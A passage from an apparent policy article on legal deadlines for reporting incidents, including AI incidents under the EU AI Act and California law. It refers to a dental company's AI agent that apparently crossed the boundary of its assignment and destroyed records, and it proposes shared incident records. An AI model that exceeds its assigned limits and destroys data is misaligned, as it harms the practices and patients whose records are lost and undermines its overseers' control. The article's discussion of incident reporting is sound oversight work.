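| A consumer product in the US may have a substantially hazardous defect | The manufacturer, importer or seller | 24 hours after learning of it |
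| A driverless vehicle in the US has a crash that kills someone or sends them to hospital | The manufacturer or operator | 5 days, under an order amended in 2025 |
| A high-risk AI system causes a serious incident in the EU | The provider | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| An organisation in Britain or the EU loses or leaks personal data | The organisation in charge of the data | Usually 72 hours |

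The AI Act's deadlines for high-risk AI will matter in practice only once its postponed duties begin. They probably won't cover the dental agent, which isn't high-risk. The data protection deadline does cover it, and applies to destroyed records as well as leaked ones. California also requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

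Hardly any of these duties apply to near-misses, which are far more common than injuries and could warn other companies. Under practice 9, operators may share near-misses with NIST and NSA after meeting their legal duties. Eurasia Review's article proposes a common record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects, so that organisations in different countries can compare cases.

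Companies have reasons not to report incidents. National Law Review expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents that courts order companies to hand over, so a frank report could later be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. Aviation regulators address a similar fear by protecting some people who report their own mistakes, and AI regulators could do the same. Until they do, the dental company can at least tell its model's supplier and the practices about serious near-misses. It need only record minor ones in its own log, provided someone reads the log when the next model arrives.
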